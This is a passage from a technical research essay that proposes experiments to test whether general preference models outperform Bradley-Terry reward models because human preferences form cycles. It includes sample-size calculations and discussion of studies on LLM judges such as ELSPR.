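Repeated training on fresh samples could explain the improvement only in self-play. If it is the sole cause, two judges should produce equally good language models after the same number of rounds and samples. The first three interventions also work on a self-play judge, and using the BT judge is already a partial version of the first.

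To break cycles at test time, researchers can have the general model compare every pair among three or more responses to a prompt, then replace its pairwise predictions with one score per response. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a least-squares method that averages the log-odds from both presentation orders and finds the BT scores that best fit these averages. The method works even when BT is false, provided that no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

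But least squares can remove more than cycles. Like BT, it ranks B first in Xing's triad, so the general model would lose accuracy on that triad even though its predictions contained no cycle.

A safer method keeps the model's verdicts wherever they form a consistent order and reverses the weakest verdict in each circular triad. This leaves Xing's triad unchanged. With more than three responses, researchers would look for the order that reverses verdicts with the smallest total preference score. Any drop in accuracy or likelihood must then come from verdicts that belonged to cycles.

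PairRM's method of giving each candidate one total score was a partial version of this test. However, the team evaluated it with automatic metrics that could not reward a model for capturing cycles, so the test still needs human judgements.

**Removing circular triads.** If a general preference model gains from learning cycles, removing the cycles from its training data should reduce its lead over the Bradley-Terry model more than removing the same number of random pairs. The test set should stay the same.

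This test fails if each pair has only one label. Suppose 10% of triads are majority cycles with a 60% majority on each pair, and the rest follow BT with win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%. With one label per pair, about 28% of the true cycles would look circular, but so would 22% of the consistent triads. True cycles would therefore make up only 12% of the triads removed, barely more than their 10% share of the data.

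Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, ran part of the removal test on language models used as judges. Qwen2.5-Max compared answers from 14 language models to each AlpacaEval question, in both presentation orders. Within each group of answers connected by loops, the team ranked the answers by their number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, about 20% of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three versions of the data and tested it on answers from seven other language models.

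| Training data | Share of test answers in a loop | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 59.9% | 66.5% |
| Random 20% removed | 60.1% | not reported |
| Loop-forming verdicts removed | 46.7% | 67.1% |

(The figures are averages over five sets of questions.)

Removing verdicts at random left the share of answers in loops almost unchanged, so the fall to 46.7% came from which verdicts the team removed. But the team doesn't report agreement with people for the randomly reduced data, so the 0.6-point gain in agreement could reflect cleaner labels, fewer labels or chance. They also trained no BT model, so the experiment can't show whether removing loops shrinks a general preference model's lead over BT.

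The share of answers in loops also overstates how common cycles are. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that the last beats the first. All seven then belong to a loop, so the measure is 100%, though only 5 of the 35 triads are circular. Besides removing cycles, the filter reduces position bias, because it keeps at most one of the two versions when a verdict changes with the order of the answers.

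**Training on simulated labels.** Researchers would fit a BT model to the human data, then use its predicted probabilities to draw a new winner for every pair. They would then train a new BT model and a general preference model on these labels. The preferences behind these labels would contain no cycles and fit the BT formula exactly, so any lead the general model still had would have to come from how the models learn.

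Pukdee and colleagues show that the speed of learning depends on the margins and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. The simulation should therefore use the same pairs as the human data, with the same number of labels on each, and its probabilities should match the noise level in the human labels. An overconfident BT model would produce labels that are too clean, which matters because Sun and colleagues found that BT lost to a classifier mainly when labels were noisy.

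Their experiment was a partial version of this test, with a scalar classifier in place of the general preference model.

The simulation may underestimate the benefit of joint reading. If the fitted BT model can't detect a bug in a program, its simulated labels won't depend on the bug, so a classifier gains nothing by finding it. Using labels from a much stronger scalar model would reduce this risk.

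Researchers could also simulate labels from the constrained general model, which allows unequal noise but no cycles. If the unconstrained model beat BT by as much on these labels as on human labels, cycles would not be needed to explain its lead.

If researchers collect many labels on all three pairs in each triad of responses, they can identify the triads where majority preferences form a cycle and check whether the general preference model beats the Bradley-Terry model on them. If cycles explain its lead, the general model should also predict the direction of each cycle correctly. A lead found only on triads without cycles would be evidence against the cycle explanation.

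Repeated labels also reveal cycles caused by reducing each comparison to a single verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (March 2025) measured intransitivity in Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise judgements on MT-Bench. Intransitivity was as high as 0.234 with the most likely verdict for each pair, but at most 0.040 after averaging over the model's distribution of verdicts. The paper also notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

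Asking some people the same question twice helps separate noise from disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how language models should use their memory of a user, people preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a usual favourite and chooses independently each time, 68% agreement implies that they choose their favourite about 80% of the time (ignoring ties on the repeat).

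The paper tested its models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones were so inconsistent. That makes the accuracy test more reliable, but a study of cycles should keep the slight preferences, because Liu and colleagues expect many cycles to occur among them.

### How many labels a triad needs

Suppose each pair in a triad has a true majority of 60%. Distinguishing one such majority from a tie with 80% power takes about 155 labels, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. But confirming a cycle requires detecting all three majorities, and with 155 labels per pair, the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising it to 80% requires about 93% power on each pair, which takes about 240 labels per pair.

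The standard approximation for the number of labels per pair is

n = {[0.82 + z × √(p(1 − p))] / (p − 0.5)}²,

where p is the majority and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.46 for 93%.

| True majority on each pair | Labels per pair, one edge | Labels per pair, all three edges | Total for the triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 615 | 960 | 2,880 |
| 60% | 155 | 240 | 720 |
| 65% | 65 | 105 | 315 |
| 67% | 55 | 80 | 240 |

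Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of labels required. Even the strongest symmetric cycle that consistent annotators can produce, in which two-thirds of them agree on each edge, requires about 80 labels per pair. The jokes used in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* come from a dataset with five human annotators per pair, and MultiPref has four.

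Testing three edges doesn't require a stricter threshold, because all three must pass. In a triad with no majority cycle, at least one edge must be tied or point the wrong way, and that edge passes at most 5% of the time. The labels need to be independent, so each should come from a different person drawn from the same population. Asking one person 240 times would measure only that person's preferences.

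Testing 1,000 triads this way would take 720,000 labels, nine times the number of pairs in the Skywork dataset used to train GPM and HRC. A two-stage design would need fewer. The first stage would collect 31 labels per pair and keep only the triads whose observed majorities form a loop. This keeps about two-thirds of the cycles in which each majority is 60%, but only about 2% of BT triads with win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%. If 5% of the triads are such cycles and the rest follow this BT pattern, about 56 triads remain. Collecting 240 new labels per pair for these brings the total to roughly 133,000 labels. The new labels must be analysed on their own, because the remaining triads were selected for looking cyclic in the original ones. The final estimate must also allow for the cycles lost in the first stage.

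Failing to find a cycle doesn't show that the preferences are consistent. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by making a violation of WST the null hypothesis. The test compares the best fit to the votes with the best fit that violates WST. If the first is sufficiently better, the test rejects the null hypothesis, which is positive evidence for a consistent order.

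At the 5% level, the test statistic must exceed 4.23. If the observed votes in a triad are exactly 60% for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 1 over 3, the statistic passes this threshold at 106 labels per pair. Since votes vary by chance, reliable confirmation would take more labels. Toyoda simulated 100 to 900 comparisons per pair with 3, 10 or 15 items. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5% in the hardest case. When the true preferences contained cycles in which each item beat the next 60% of the time, the test never wrongly classified them as consistent in 2,000 trials. But the test requires the same number of labels on every pair, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary reward-model data.

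### Objections to the tests

A transitivity constraint may make training harder. The unconstrained GPM might pass through cyclic predictions on its way to a good ranking, while the constrained version gets stuck. The unconstrained GPM could then outperform the constrained one even if people's preferences contained no cycles.

Some evidence suggests that transitive structure can help a reward model. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian language model, added inferred pairs to the reward model's training data, such as A over C when A beat B and B beat C. Removing these pairs lowered the reward model's results on every metric. However, removing them also left less training data, and adding transitive pairs is different from building transitivity into the model.

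Two of the tests above address the optimisation problem. Researchers could train both GPM versions on labels simulated from the constrained one. If the unconstrained version still did better, it would have a training advantage unrelated to cycles. They could also break the unconstrained version's cycles at test time. If its lead over the constrained version remained, the lead would not depend on predicting cycles, even if the freedom to form them had helped during training.

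Removing circular triads is an ambiguous test because it also removes many noisy labels. Wrong labels and random labels on ties both create circular triads, so removing them can help BT catch up even if no real cycle is removed. The data cleaning by Liu and colleagues has the same problem, because checking labels against a scalar reward model could remove both errors and real cycles.

Removing random pairs is too weak a control, because their labels are less noisy on average than those of pairs in circular triads. A better control would remove consistent triads with the same vote shares. For every cycle with three 60% majorities, researchers would remove a triad in which 60% prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. The removed labels would then be equally noisy in both conditions, and only the direction of one edge would differ. If the general model's lead over BT shrank more when the cycles were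 removed, noise could not explain the difference.
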